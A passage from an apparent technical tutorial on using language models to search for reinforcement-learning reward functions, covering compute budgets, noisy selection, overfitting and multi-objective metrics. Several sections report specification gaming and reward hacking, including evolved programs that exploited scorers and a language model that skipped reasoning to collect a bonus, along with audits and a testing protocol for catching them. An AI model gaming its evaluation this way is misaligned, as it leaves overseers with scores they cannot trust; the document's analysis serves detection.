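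With the same number of tokens, independent sampling therefore gets about six times as many attempts as evolution. In this comparison, evolution outperformed independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on a geometry problem about placing points, the margin was 23% to 28%. The other tasks were packing circles, scheduling database transactions, planning data broadcasts and scheduling work for language-model servers.

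None of the five tasks was reward search. Scoring their programs takes little compute, so tokens make up most of the cost, whereas scoring a reward function requires a training run. On the two-handed tasks, ARBO uses about 199,000 tokens per candidate and *Eureka* about 7,400, but training each candidate takes an hour on average. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives costs that work out at $0.29 per million tokens for an open model and $0.50 per GPU-hour. At those prices, an ARBO candidate costs 6 cents in tokens and 50 cents in training. The same money would buy *Eureka* about 11% more candidates, far too few to explain the difference in their results. With a model ten times as expensive, however, ARBO's tokens would cost about as much as its training, so a fair report should give both token and training costs.

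Independent sampling can still compete with iterating over several rounds when both use the same number of training runs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested this with *Eureka* on ten robot-arm tasks. With 16 candidates in total, seven tasks showed no clear difference between writing them all at once and spreading them over several rounds. On the other three, a single round did worst. With 80 candidates, five rounds of 16 were no better on average than one round of 80. More rounds did help in the earlier experiments with a pen cap and a robot hand, but those tasks were harder and the model was different. A designer can start with a large round and run a second only if the best candidate falls short of the required score.

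### Working out a budget

The cost of a search is a simple product:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = S \times N \times K \times n \times h$$

$S$ is the number of complete searches, $N$ the number of rounds and $K$ the number of candidates per round. Each candidate gets $n$ training runs of $h$ GPU-hours. In the driving task, Hazra and colleagues trained 16 policies at a time on 16 A100 GPUs, and each round took about 50 hours. With seven rounds and one run per candidate, a search trains 112 policies and costs

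$$1 \times 7 \times 16 \times 1 \times 50 = 5{,}600 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

This is 350 hours, or just over two weeks, if all 16 GPUs run without interruption. On the humanoid and door tasks a round took 24 hours, which gives 2,688 GPU-hours. Other searches have used far less compute. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a search over 50 rewards for training a language model took about 40 hours on one GPU.

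| Search | Policies | Hours per policy | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, Hazra and colleagues | 112 | 50 | 5,600 |
| Humanoid or door, Hazra and colleagues | 112 | 24 | 2,688 |
| Two-handed tasks, Li and colleagues | 128 | 1.0 | 128 |
| Language-model reasoning, *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Humanoid walking or crawling, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | 40 | 0.6 | 24 |

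The totals are only a rough guide because the GPUs differ, but training time per policy affects them far more than the number of candidates does. Driving policies take a long time to train partly because the agent learns from camera images in a detailed simulator. A designer should time one full training run before deciding anything else.

Training each driving candidate three times to reduce noise would triple the search's compute to 16,800 GPU-hours. Running three complete searches would take the same amount. Liu and colleagues do this to handle the randomness of the language model, and they keep the best of the three results. A competing method should then get three searches as well. Training each candidate once and saving the repeats for the end takes less compute. Retraining the winner and one comparison reward with five new seeds each would add 500 GPU-hours to the driving search, or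 about 9%.

The number of rounds is the easiest thing to cut. In Hazra and colleagues' experiments, improvement levelled off by the fifth round, so the last two used 1,600 GPU-hours on the driving task for little gain. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a language model searched for control programs instead of rewards. In half of its 52 runs, the best program appeared by the fourth iteration, and at equal budgets, runs of 10 to 20 iterations did better than runs of 30.

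### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Zhao and colleagues reduce the time per candidate with a three-stage search that puts off full training. Their robot has to cross a space with up to 20 moving people.

The first stage trains nothing. It uses 100 recorded scenarios, each with ten different robot paths. At each moment $f$ of scenario $j$, a fixed rule ranks the ten paths by success, then progress, then collisions. The candidate reward function $R$ ranks them by the reward they have collected so far. The candidate's score is the average agreement between the two rankings:

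$$\text{Score}(R) = \text{mean}_{j}\,\big(\text{mean}_{f}\;\rho_{j,f}(R)\big)$$

The inner mean is over the moments of one scenario, and the outer mean is over the 100 scenarios. Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Eight candidates evolve for ten generations, and each generation takes a few minutes of CPU time.

In the second stage, each candidate is used to train a small policy for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the reward based on the results. This happens 16 times. The third stage has three rounds of full training, with ten million steps per policy. The 128 short runs together take about a million steps, a tenth of one full run.

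The search took 9.2 GPU-hours. CARD, a system that fully trains every reward that passes a preliminary check, took 36, so the saving was 74%. The table shows how robots did with the reward available after each stage:

| Reward function | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward for this robot | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| After the first stage | 90.1% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| After the second | 92.9% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
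| After the third | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

Most of the gain in success came from the short training runs. Full training barely changed the success rate, but it reduced collisions and increased timeouts. The final robot spent 7.7% of its time in places where people were about to walk, compared with 4.2% under the standard reward. Rewards from *Eureka* and CARD had nearly the same effect, so the low-compute stages are probably not the cause.

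The main risk is that a quick test rejects a reward function that would have done well in full training. Zhao and colleagues argue that the stages agree, citing the similar distributions of scores in each. This is weak evidence, since the distributions would look the same even if the best candidates in one stage were the worst in the next. A designer can check whether the stages agree by training about ten candidates both briefly and fully, then calculating the correlation $\rho$ between the two rankings. A low $\rho$ means the brief runs are too short to predict how candidates will rank after full training.

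A preliminary check can also be useless. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried one that required a candidate to give an expert's recorded behaviour more reward than random behaviour. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, presumably because a strong model rarely makes such a basic mistake.

### Stopping weak candidates early

Another way to save time is to start every candidate on full training and stop those that fall behind. In *successive halving*, the search stops the worse half at each of several checkpoints. Suppose 16 candidates train for an eighth of a full run, the best eight continue to a quarter, the best four to a half and the best two to the end. In units of full runs, this costs

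$$16 \times \tfrac{1}{8} + 8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 5$$

instead of 16. Seven rounds of the driving search would then take 1,750 GPU-hours. *ORSO* (2024) makes the division of training time more flexible. After each step it uses the results so far to choose which candidate's policy to train next.

Measured savings are smaller than in this example, and most come from work on related problems. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) used successive halving to choose a training setting for image generators and robots. The method used about half as much compute as trying every option and worked on most tasks, but it missed the best option for one robot. *LLMZero* (2026) searches for training strategies and leaves the reward fixed. Its language model checked the curves every 15 minutes and stopped 62% of runs early, which saved an estimated 40% to 60% of GPU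 use.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small test of early stopping in reward search on four robot-arm tasks. One version of the search used 10.7 million simulation steps when it stopped runs early based on the candidate's own reward, and 24.8 million when it didn't. It scored no better without early stopping, but with only three seeds the test could have missed a moderate loss from stopping early.

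Early stopping favours rewards that produce fast initial progress. A reward that makes the agent practise a difficult skill first may score poorly an eighth of the way through training but well at the end. When the metric is sparse, all candidates may still score zero at the first checkpoint, and the search would then stop half of them at random. The first checkpoint should therefore come after the scores have begun to differ.

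### Sharing experience between candidates

Running the simulator can take up much of the computation in training, and all candidates for a task use the same simulator. *LaRes* takes advantage of this by training one agent for each reward function in a population and storing all the agents' experience in a shared memory. Each stored step consists of a state, an action and the next state, none of which depends on the reward. The system can therefore calculate the reward each candidate would have given for that step, and every agent can learn from it.

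The system lets agents that have been doing well collect more of the data, while still trying the others. At intervals, the language model rewrites the weaker rewards using the best one as a basis, and their agents restart as copies of the best agent. With 16 candidates, one simulated step can provide training data for all 16 agents, although each agent still has to learn separately. This saves more time when the simulator is slow, so it should help most on tasks like driving from images.

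Sharing works only with *off-policy* learning algorithms, such as Q-learning and SAC, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. The Isaac Gym and two-handed experiments use PPO, which needs fresh data from the policy it is training.

*Efficient Language-Instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) shares the policy instead of the data. Each new candidate starts from a mixture of the previous best policy and a random one, and short trial runs determine the proportions. The paper reports large improvements with less training data. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* added a simpler version to other methods, starting each candidate from the best policy so far, and found no clear effect on the scores.

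Both kinds of sharing change what fitness measures. In the reward design problem, a candidate's score depends on what a fresh agent learns from it. With sharing, an agent may succeed because it inherited a skill learned under another reward, and a fresh agent may be unable to learn that skill from the candidate reward alone. This is harmless if the designer only wants the trained policy, but a designer who wants to reuse the reward has to train a new agent on it from scratch.

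## Testing the winning reward function

A search ends with one reward function and the score of an agent trained on it. That score usually overstates how good the reward function is, because the search selected for high scores. The training run may have been lucky, or the reward function may suit only one learning algorithm or environment. The agent may also have found a way to score well without doing what the designer wants. Retraining with new seeds shows whether the first run was lucky, but if the first agent exploited the metric, the new ones probably will too, so the winning reward function needs more than one kind of test.

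### Selection on noise

Suppose a search trains 80 candidates that are all equally good. Averaged over many training runs, each would score 0.60, but a single run misses this value by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 80 such readings lies on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean (if the errors follow a normal distribution), so the search ends with a best score of about

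$$0.60 + 2.43 \times 0.05 \approx 0.72$$

When the designer retrains with the winning reward function and a new seed, the expected score is 0.60 again, so the search has found no improvement despite the 12-point gain in its log. The best measured score would be about 0.69 with 16 candidates and about 0.73 with 128.

Real candidates differ in quality, so some of a winner's lead is usually genuine. Let $\mu$ be the average true score of the candidates, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their true scores and $s$ the standard deviation of the noise. If both are normal, the best estimate of the true score behind a reading $x$ is

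$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}\,(x - \mu)$$

With $\mu = 0.60$ and $\sigma = s = 0.05$, the best of 80 candidates scores about 0.77, but its true value is about 0.69, so half of its lead over the mean is luck. A designer can estimate the fraction in this formula by training about 20 randomly chosen candidates again with new seeds and correlating the two sets of scores.

Using the same seed for every candidate does not remove luck, because different reward functions send training down different paths from the same start. Li and colleagues ran all their searches on seed 0. They retrained the winners with seeds 1 to 5, but only to plot training curves, so the success rates in their main comparison come from the same runs they used to select the winners. On traffic signals, they also score each run by its lowest average delay in any of 40 training episodes, which adds a second selection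 of the best result. On the power grid, they call the 16 scoring scenarios "held-out", but the search picks the winner by its average score on those scenarios, so that score doesn't measure how the winner would do on new ones.

The remedy is to measure the winner again on seeds and data that weren't used to choose it. This applies to every round of selection, so the final choice needs new runs of its own. If the designer in the example retrains the top five candidates five times each and keeps the one with the best average, that average will be about 0.63, although all five have a true average of 0.60.

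### A test set that did the selecting

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* ranked candidate reward functions by their scores on the test set. It trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to solve school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark, which has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions. A larger language model wrote 50 reward functions over five rounds. The search trained the small model with each one, together with three fixed rewards for correct answers and correct format, and put the resulting ranking into the larger model's next prompt. The test questions therefore influenced which rewards the larger model wrote as well as which one won.

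The ranking used a measure called F1, which is normally a compromise between two kinds of error. As the paper defines it, F1 equals $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the share of all test questions answered correctly, so it gives the same order as plain accuracy but looks higher. The best F1 of 0.795 means that the model got 66% of the questions right. In terms of accuracy, the main results are:

| Rewards used in training | Test questions correct |
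|---|---|
| The three fixed rewards | 43.8% |
| Fixed rewards and the best single candidate | 64.9% |
| Fixed rewards and the best combination of five candidates | 66.0% |
| The same combination, second seed | 65.2% |
| The same combination, third seed | 62.7% |

The paper reports an average of 64.6% over three seeds, including the run that won the selection. The two new runs alone average 64.0%. With a spread of about 1.7 points between seeds, picking the best of 50 equally good candidates would add only about 4 points by chance, too little to explain a gain of more than 20.

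However, the new runs used the same 1,319 questions, so they don't show how well the rewards work on other questions. Ranking the candidates on unused training questions would have avoided this with almost no downside. Each candidate trained for 500 steps with a batch of four, which uses at most 2,000 of the 7,473 training questions.

The study also tested whether ranking mattered by combining five candidates drawn at random. Accuracy fell to 2.4%, and the paper concludes that the ranked feedback produced the gain. But the draw included a reward that had scored 3.0% when tested alone. Only three of the 50 rewards reduced accuracy that severely, and a random five would include none of them about 72% of the time. The random combination should therefore be tested repeatedly with new draws, just as the winning reward should be tested repeatedly.

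### Rewards that suit one learner

Testing the reward on new seeds still uses the learning algorithm and settings from the search. Booth and colleagues also varied the algorithm and settings. They call a reward function *overfit* if it performs better than some alternative under the setups used to design it but worse than that alternative over the wider range of setups.

They returned to the grid with food and water and tested 5,196 reward functions, training ten Q-learning agents on each for 2,000 episodes. They ranked the functions by the number of steps the agents spent fed during training, and repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates. Neural-network algorithms take longer to train, so they tested those on 107 reward functions that experts had written. The table compares the rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of functions that two rankings put in the same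 order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| What changed | $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to Q-learning | 0.13 |
| The four other pairs among PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A $\tau$ of 0.07 means that, ties aside, two reward functions keep their order about 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Some of this is noise, since even two repeats of the same setup would not agree perfectly. But the best functions also changed. Booth and colleagues retested the best function for one setup against the top three from another, with 1,000 agents each, and it was significantly better in 16 of 18 tests.

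One of their examples also shows selection on noise. They looked for the reward function whose results differed most between two algorithms. With the function they chose, DDQN averaged 232,055 fed steps in the first ten runs and A2C averaged 107. In 30 further runs, the midpoints of the confidence intervals were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The difference was real, but choosing the function with the largest observed difference had nearly doubled the estimate.

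For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the task metric itself, which gives one point for each step on which the agent is fed. A test of a winning reward should therefore compare it with the task metric, even if an earlier trial with another algorithm ruled the metric out.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for this world. They then retrained the reward functions each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people they could assess, 15 had discarded a function that beat their final choice by a clear margin with at least one algorithm. One person discarded a function that produced 138,092 fed steps with DDQN and kept one that produced 1,031. Some people may have met this criterion by luck, because someone who tried four functions had nine chances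 to meet it, one for each of the three discarded functions with each of the three algorithms.

The evidence that people wrote faulty rewards is stronger. For each final reward function, Booth and colleagues calculated a nearly optimal policy and checked whether it did the task as well as the policy for the metric. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the functions passed, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. One function that failed gave a reward of 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, so when food was far away, the best policy was to avoid thirst and never eat. Most participants had rated how good each state seemed, without considering that an agent adds up its rewards over time.

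A search can make the same mistake without the designer noticing, because it scores reward functions only by what agents learn in a limited time. This may have happened in the earlier template search, where the wheeled robot's reward function gives a high reward for standing still in open space. To check, the designer can train an agent on the winning reward function for several times the usual length. If the agent's reward keeps rising while the metric falls, the function rewards something else more than the task.

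Overfitting the reward function to one learning algorithm does little harm if the designer only wants the trained policy. It matters when someone reuses the reward with another algorithm or uses it to compare algorithms. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two reward functions, one to specify the task and one to treat as a setting of the learning algorithm.

### New roads

A reward can also fit the search environment too closely. Hazra and colleagues trained new agents with the best driving reward from *REvolve* in two other settings. One had lanes and a different landscape but similar traffic, and the other was the heavier-traffic test described earlier.

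| Driver | Fitness, new landscape | Steps completed of 1,500 | Fitness, heavier traffic | Steps completed of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| Agent with the reward from *REvolve* | 0.86 | 1,146 | 0.68 | 135 |
| Agent with the expert's reward | 0.71 | 710 | 0.48 | 71 |

The searched reward kept its lead over the expert's in both settings, but the agent's competence did not transfer. Although the agent reached about 90% of the human's fitness in both, it completed only 76% of the steps on average in the new landscape and 14% in heavier traffic.

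Hazra and colleagues suspect that the agent's vision system sometimes fails to detect oncoming cars, in which case a better reward might not help. A designer could test this by giving the agent the positions of other cars directly and retraining it with the same reward. If the agent then finishes its runs, the problem is its vision.

The experiment trained new agents in each setting, so it tests the reward function. Running the original agent on the new roads would test its policy, and a designer who plans to deploy a policy without further training needs that second test.

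### High scores for unwanted behaviour

When an agent exploits its reward function, the search can usually detect it because the metric falls. In the language-model study, two rewards that the model exploited ranked near the bottom. One gave a bonus for correct answers with at most 30 words of reasoning. The model learned to skip the reasoning and write an arbitrary number, and it got 1,270 of the 1,319 questions wrong. The other penalised any reasoning that contained the correct answer, so the model learned to avoid that number and guess.

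Exploiting the metric is more dangerous, because selection favours it. DeepMind (2020) describes *specification gaming* as exploiting a loophole in the stated task at the expense of the intended outcome, and attributes it to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. A stronger search does not fix that. Suppose one candidate in 200 trains an agent that finds a loophole and outscores every agent that doesn't use one. The chance that a search includes such a candidate is 8% with 16 candidates, 47% with 128, and over 99% with 1,000. As the search grows, the reported score rises, but the winner may become less useful.

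Evolution in simulators has a long record of producing behavior that scores well but isn't what the researcher wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects researchers' anecdotes of this. In one, a researcher scored simulated creatures on speed, hoping they would learn to walk, but evolution produced tall, stiff bodies that gained speed by falling over.

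The best recent measurements come from searches for programs. Oved and colleagues audited their runs and found that the best transaction schedule had scored five times the baseline by placing only 3 of 300 transactions. The top 69 distinct programs from the worst-affected search all used this exploit. After the audit, that search method's advantage over independent sampling on the task fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

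Rerunning a program doesn't always expose an exploit. In the data-broadcast task, the simulator took its prices from the submitted plan, so a plan could reduce its calculated cost by listing lower prices. The low cost reappeared on every run, and Oved and colleagues found the problem only by comparing the plan's network with the real one.

Language models can also produce exploits that a designer is unlikely to think of. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user of AlphaEvolve, in which a language model evolves programs, reported that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". A separate agent checked each experiment for known loopholes before the search began, which helped, but exploits remained common. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) adds a check during the search. A second agent reads the code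 of each candidate that passes evaluation, and any candidate it flags as an exploit cannot become a parent.

In reward search, keeping the scoring code out of a candidate's reach prevents tricks like the redefined list, but agents can still exploit the simulator or a gap in the metric. Reading the reward code may not reveal these exploits, so someone has to look at the rollouts.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of robot reward searches. The closest is a small audit in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. The best single reward there was given for writing at least three lines of reasoning, regardless of content. Right answers averaged 6.5 lines and wrong ones 5.5, and a larger share of the lines in right answers contained arithmetic. If the model had been padding its answers to get the reward, wrong answers should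 have had as many lines as right ones. Simple padding is therefore unlikely, though the paper notes that this doesn't rule out subtler exploits.

A second check in the same study is more revealing. The metric counts an answer only if the model puts it between the correct tags. The researchers rescored some of the models with a lenient rule that also accepts a number elsewhere in the output:

| Candidates added to the fixed rewards | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
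|---|---|---|
| Best combination of five | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Top three | 58.5% | 67.7% |

The combination of five leads by 7.5 points under the strict rule, but the lead disappears under the lenient rule. The two models solve about the same number of problems, and the one trained with the combination is better at using the tags. The paper gives no lenient score for the fixed rewards alone, so better formatting may also explain part of the main gain over 43.8%.

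### From the simulator to a real robot

A simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that *Eureka* will then favour reward functions that don't penalise such behaviour. They therefore prompt the language model to include safety terms, such as stability and smooth motion, but leave the fitness score unchanged. After the reward search, they train policies under varied physical conditions, such as friction, using 16 configurations that the language model suggests.

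They tested the policies on a real four-legged robot that was supposed to run at 2 metres per second:

| Reward function | Varied physics in training | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| *Eureka*, without the safety instruction | No | 0.00 |
| *DrEureka* | No | 1.21 |
| *DrEureka*, average of 16 configurations | Yes | 1.66 |
| *DrEureka*, best of 16 configurations | Yes | 1.83 |
| Human-designed | Yes | 1.32 |

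The first two rows compare searches with and without the instruction. Without it, the reward that won in simulation produced a robot that could not walk in the lab and scored zero. Luck in the two searches could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The instruction affects which rewards the model writes, but selection still depends on the original score. Two candidates that run equally fast in simulation get the same score even if one is gentler, so a longer search might still drift towards rewards whose safety terms have little effect. A designer who knows a limit the robot must respect, such as a maximum motor torque, can give zero fitness to any rollout that exceeds it.

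Ma and colleagues could not rank the 16 configurations in simulation, because each policy had trained under different conditions, so they tested all of them on the real robot and reported both the best and the average result. The average is the fairer figure to compare with the human design, since the best configuration was chosen using the same trials that produced its score. The choice between best and average matters more on their other task, where a robot hand turns a cube for 20 seconds. The best configuration turned the cube 2.9 times as far as the human design did, but the average across configurations was only 1.4 times as far.

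### A test protocol

1. **Fix the comparison before testing.** Write down the metric, the score the winner must reach and the rewards it must beat. These should include the metric itself and the best existing reward, both with properly tuned learning settings.
2. **Retrain on new seeds and score on new scenarios.** Train at least five agents on each reward and report the mean and the spread, never the best run. If the difference that matters is as large as the standard deviation between runs, about eight agents per reward are needed to make it twice its standard error.
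3. **Train for longer.** Give one or two agents several times the usual training and plot both the reward and the metric. The metric should not fall as the reward rises.
4. **Change the learner.** Try another discount factor, another learning rate and one other algorithm. A designer who will use only the trained policy can skip this.
5. **Change the environment.** Use at least one setting that is harder than the original. Retrain there to test the reward, run the existing policy there to test the policy, and report how much of the task the agent completes as well as its score.
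6. **Watch rollouts.** Include the highest-scoring ones, where exploits are most likely, and some chosen at random. Li and colleagues warn that a text record of scores and training curves can miss unnatural movement. Also compute a few measures that the search did not use, such as energy or peak force.
7. **Close any loophole and test again.** Correct the metric and rescore the saved policies of all candidates, which needs new rollouts but no new training. An honest candidate may already be among them. Then retrain the new leader and check that the unwanted behaviour has gone.
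8. **Report how much searching there was.** Give the number of candidates, searches and training runs behind the winner. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how evaluations of language models fail, recommends that reports on exploits also state whether the system could inspect the scoring code, what rule decided that something was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after the loophole was closed.

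If the winner fails and the designer uses these results to choose another candidate, the test seeds and scenarios have become part of the selection. The designer then needs new ones to test the next winner, so it helps to set aside several batches of scenarios before the search starts.

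## Recognising tasks that have no single metric

For a racing car alone on the track, lap time is enough to expose a bad reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) quotes a team whose reward kept a simulated racing car near the centre of the track. The team admitted that this was partly why the car did not take the best line. A search that ranked candidates by lap time would have dropped that reward once another produced a faster car.

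Lap time is no longer enough when other cars are on the track, because a driver can gain a second by forcing a rival onto the grass. The designer can add a penalty for contact, but then someone has to decide how many seconds to add for a collision and who caused it. Driving on public roads involves more criteria. Knox and colleagues name progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car.

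A task can lack a single metric for five reasons, and each causes a different fault in the search. There may be no agreed way to weigh the goals against each other. People may recognise good behaviour without being able to state what makes it good. Judges may disagree. The worst harms may be too rare to appear in the rollouts. The surroundings may change in response to the agent.

### Goals with no agreed exchange rate

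Suppose a search for a driving reward has trained three policies, each with a progress score and a comfort score between 0 and 1. The last two columns combine these scores with different weights.

| Policy | Progress | Comfort | 0.7 progress + 0.3 comfort | 0.3 progress + 0.7 comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.785 | 0.565 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.746 | 0.674 |

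The order is A, C, B with the first set of weights and B, C, A with the second. If $w$ is the weight on progress and $1-w$ the weight on comfort, no weights put C first, because C beats A only when $w$ is below 0.595 and beats B only when $w$ is above 0.643. But neither A nor B is better than C on both goals. On a graph of comfort against progress, C lies just below the straight line from A to B. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) cites the general result that a fixed weighted sum can't reach trade-offs where the curve of best options bends inwards like this.

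C may still be the policy people want. A taxi company could run A on two trips in five and B on the rest, which would give the same average progress as C and slightly higher average comfort (0.64). But two passengers in five would get a ride that scores 0.40 for comfort. A company that wants as much progress as possible while every ride scores at least 0.6 for comfort would choose C.

A search with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 reports the reward function that trained A as the best one found, but this result mostly reflects the choice of 0.7 as a weight. Because A's reward function has many offspring and B's has few, after several generations the population may contain nothing that trains a comfortable car. A designer who then changes the weights has to search again.

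The number of terms a formula gives to one quality can also act as a weight. *From Likelihood to Utility* (2026) ranks possible paths for a self-driving car by a nine-part score, in which progress has a weight of 5 and each of two comfort measures has a weight of 2. If both comfort measures equalled the comfort score in the table, the ratio of progress to comfort would be 5 to 4, which would put B first. With only one comfort measure, the ratio would be 5 to 2, which would put A first. So a decision to measure comfort in two ways can change which policy the search returns.

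Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money, as the power-grid score does. Governments already price some of the hardest items. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Other items are still hard to price. Breaking the law, for example, can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and it also harms other people.

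Even progress alone is hard to score. If a metric measures the share of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest before they begin, though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second car.

### The price of a crash in driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. They used three imaginary trips to work out what each reward function implied about the risk of a crash: one where the car reaches its destination, one where it drives well but crashes halfway, and one where it stays parked.

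The calculation was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave a higher total for crashing than for staying parked. For example, if a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses $P$ points in a crash, crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns $5 - P$ points. Staying parked earns 0, so crashing scores higher whenever the penalty is below 5.

A larger penalty still implies an acceptable rate of crashes. Let $p$ be the chance that a trip succeeds. The reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

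$$p \times 10 + (1-p)(5 - P) = 0$$

Solving this for $p$ and converting to distance shows that, with 1 point per kilometre and a penalty of $P$ points per crash, any car that drives more than $P$ kilometres per crash earns a positive total reward. A car that crashes every 100 kilometres breaks even under a penalty of 100, so that penalty is more lenient than it sounds.

Knox and colleagues compared these break-even distances with rough estimates for human drivers. None of the nine functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would accept a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine comes from the racing simulation, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

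Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. A beginner crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. An evolutionary search can avoid this problem because its reward and fitness score are separate functions. The reward can be lenient enough for a beginner to learn from, while the fitness score applies the realistic penalty. The test of the three trips therefore matters most for the fitness metric.

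Hazra and colleagues' driving metric probably fails this test. A car parked on its intended line would get only the half of the score given for position, while a car that drove perfectly and then crashed would score close to 1.

By contrast, *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a search similar to *Eureka*'s but measures success only by collisions. The prompt asks the language model for a reward that teaches a car to reach a high speed, avoid collisions and keep to the right. But a test drive succeeds if the car gets through 40 decision frames without a collision, whatever its speed or lane.

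Over three traffic settings with 100 scenarios each, the rewards found by search had a success rate 22% higher on average than the simulator's expert-written reward. This is evidence of fewer crashes, but it doesn't show whether the cars did better on the other two goals, speed and keeping right, since a slow car in the left lane can succeed as often as a fast one in the right lane.

The language model still had to decide how much weight to give speed. In a revision that Han and colleagues print, it changes the reward from the smallest of three terms to a weighted sum, with 0.6 for avoiding collisions, 0.2 for speed and 0.2 for lane position. A success rate based on collisions can't show whether the weights for speed and lane position are right.

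### Standards people recognise but cannot state

Hazra and colleagues cite Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know more than they can tell. Knox and colleagues give an example from driving. A passenger may be frightened when the driver brakes later than the passenger would have, even if the car stops in good time, because for a moment they don't know whether the driver has seen the hazard. Most people would recognise this fear, but a formula for it would have to include what the passenger expected.

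Designers usually fill such a gap with a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to accompany good driving. Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly rewarded behaviour of this kind, such as steering straight, staying near the middle of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles or not changing lanes. Each is sensible most of the time, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a driver who is swerving.

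A proxy does the most harm when it is part of the metric, because the search then selects rewards that optimise it. If the metric penalises lane changes, the search may well select a reward that trains the car never to change lanes.

Asking passengers to rate each ride avoids the formula, but Knox and colleagues warn that such ratings are biased and that asking after every trip may annoy people. They suggest also looking at whether passengers use the service again. Repeat use measures something people care about, but the data arrive far too late to rank 16 candidates overnight.

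*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has a language model write the metrics from a description of the task. This saves work, but the model still has to express the same unstated standard as a formula. Other searches don't use a formula. Hazra and colleagues have people compare recorded drives, and the Gran Turismo system has a model make the comparison.

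### Judges who disagree

People may be unsure how much comfort is worth, or they may be sure but disagree. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and local residents among those with a stake in how a car drives. They add that the right balance may differ between regions, and even for the same car in different situations, so an ideal design might need several reward functions.

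If the search averages the judges' scores, the mix of judges acts as a hidden weight. Suppose one judge uses the weights 0.7 and 0.3 from the example above, and another uses the reverse. Their average scores are 0.675 for A, 0.750 for B and 0.710 for C, so B wins. With two judges of the first kind and one of the second, the averages are 0.712, 0.743 and 0.722, and B still wins. With four of the first kind and one of the second, A wins, even though the policies and each kind of judge's weights are unchanged.

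The counting method also matters. A third judge who insists on a comfort score of at least 0.6 would put C first. This judge and the one who prefers comfort would choose C over A, while this judge and the one who prefers progress would choose C over B. C would win both votes by two to one, although it could never win on a weighted sum.

Voting can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose a passenger ranks three policies X, Y, Z, a cyclist ranks them Y, Z, X and a regulator ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. A search that replaces its current policy whenever most judges prefer another could cycle through these three until its budget ran out, logging an improvement every time.

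Disagreement also adds noise if different people judge different candidates. A reward function may lose to a worse one because cautious passengers rated its car and people in a hurry rated the other. The designer can reduce this noise by having the same judges score every candidate, but the search then optimises for those judges' tastes.

### Harms too rare to appear in the rollouts

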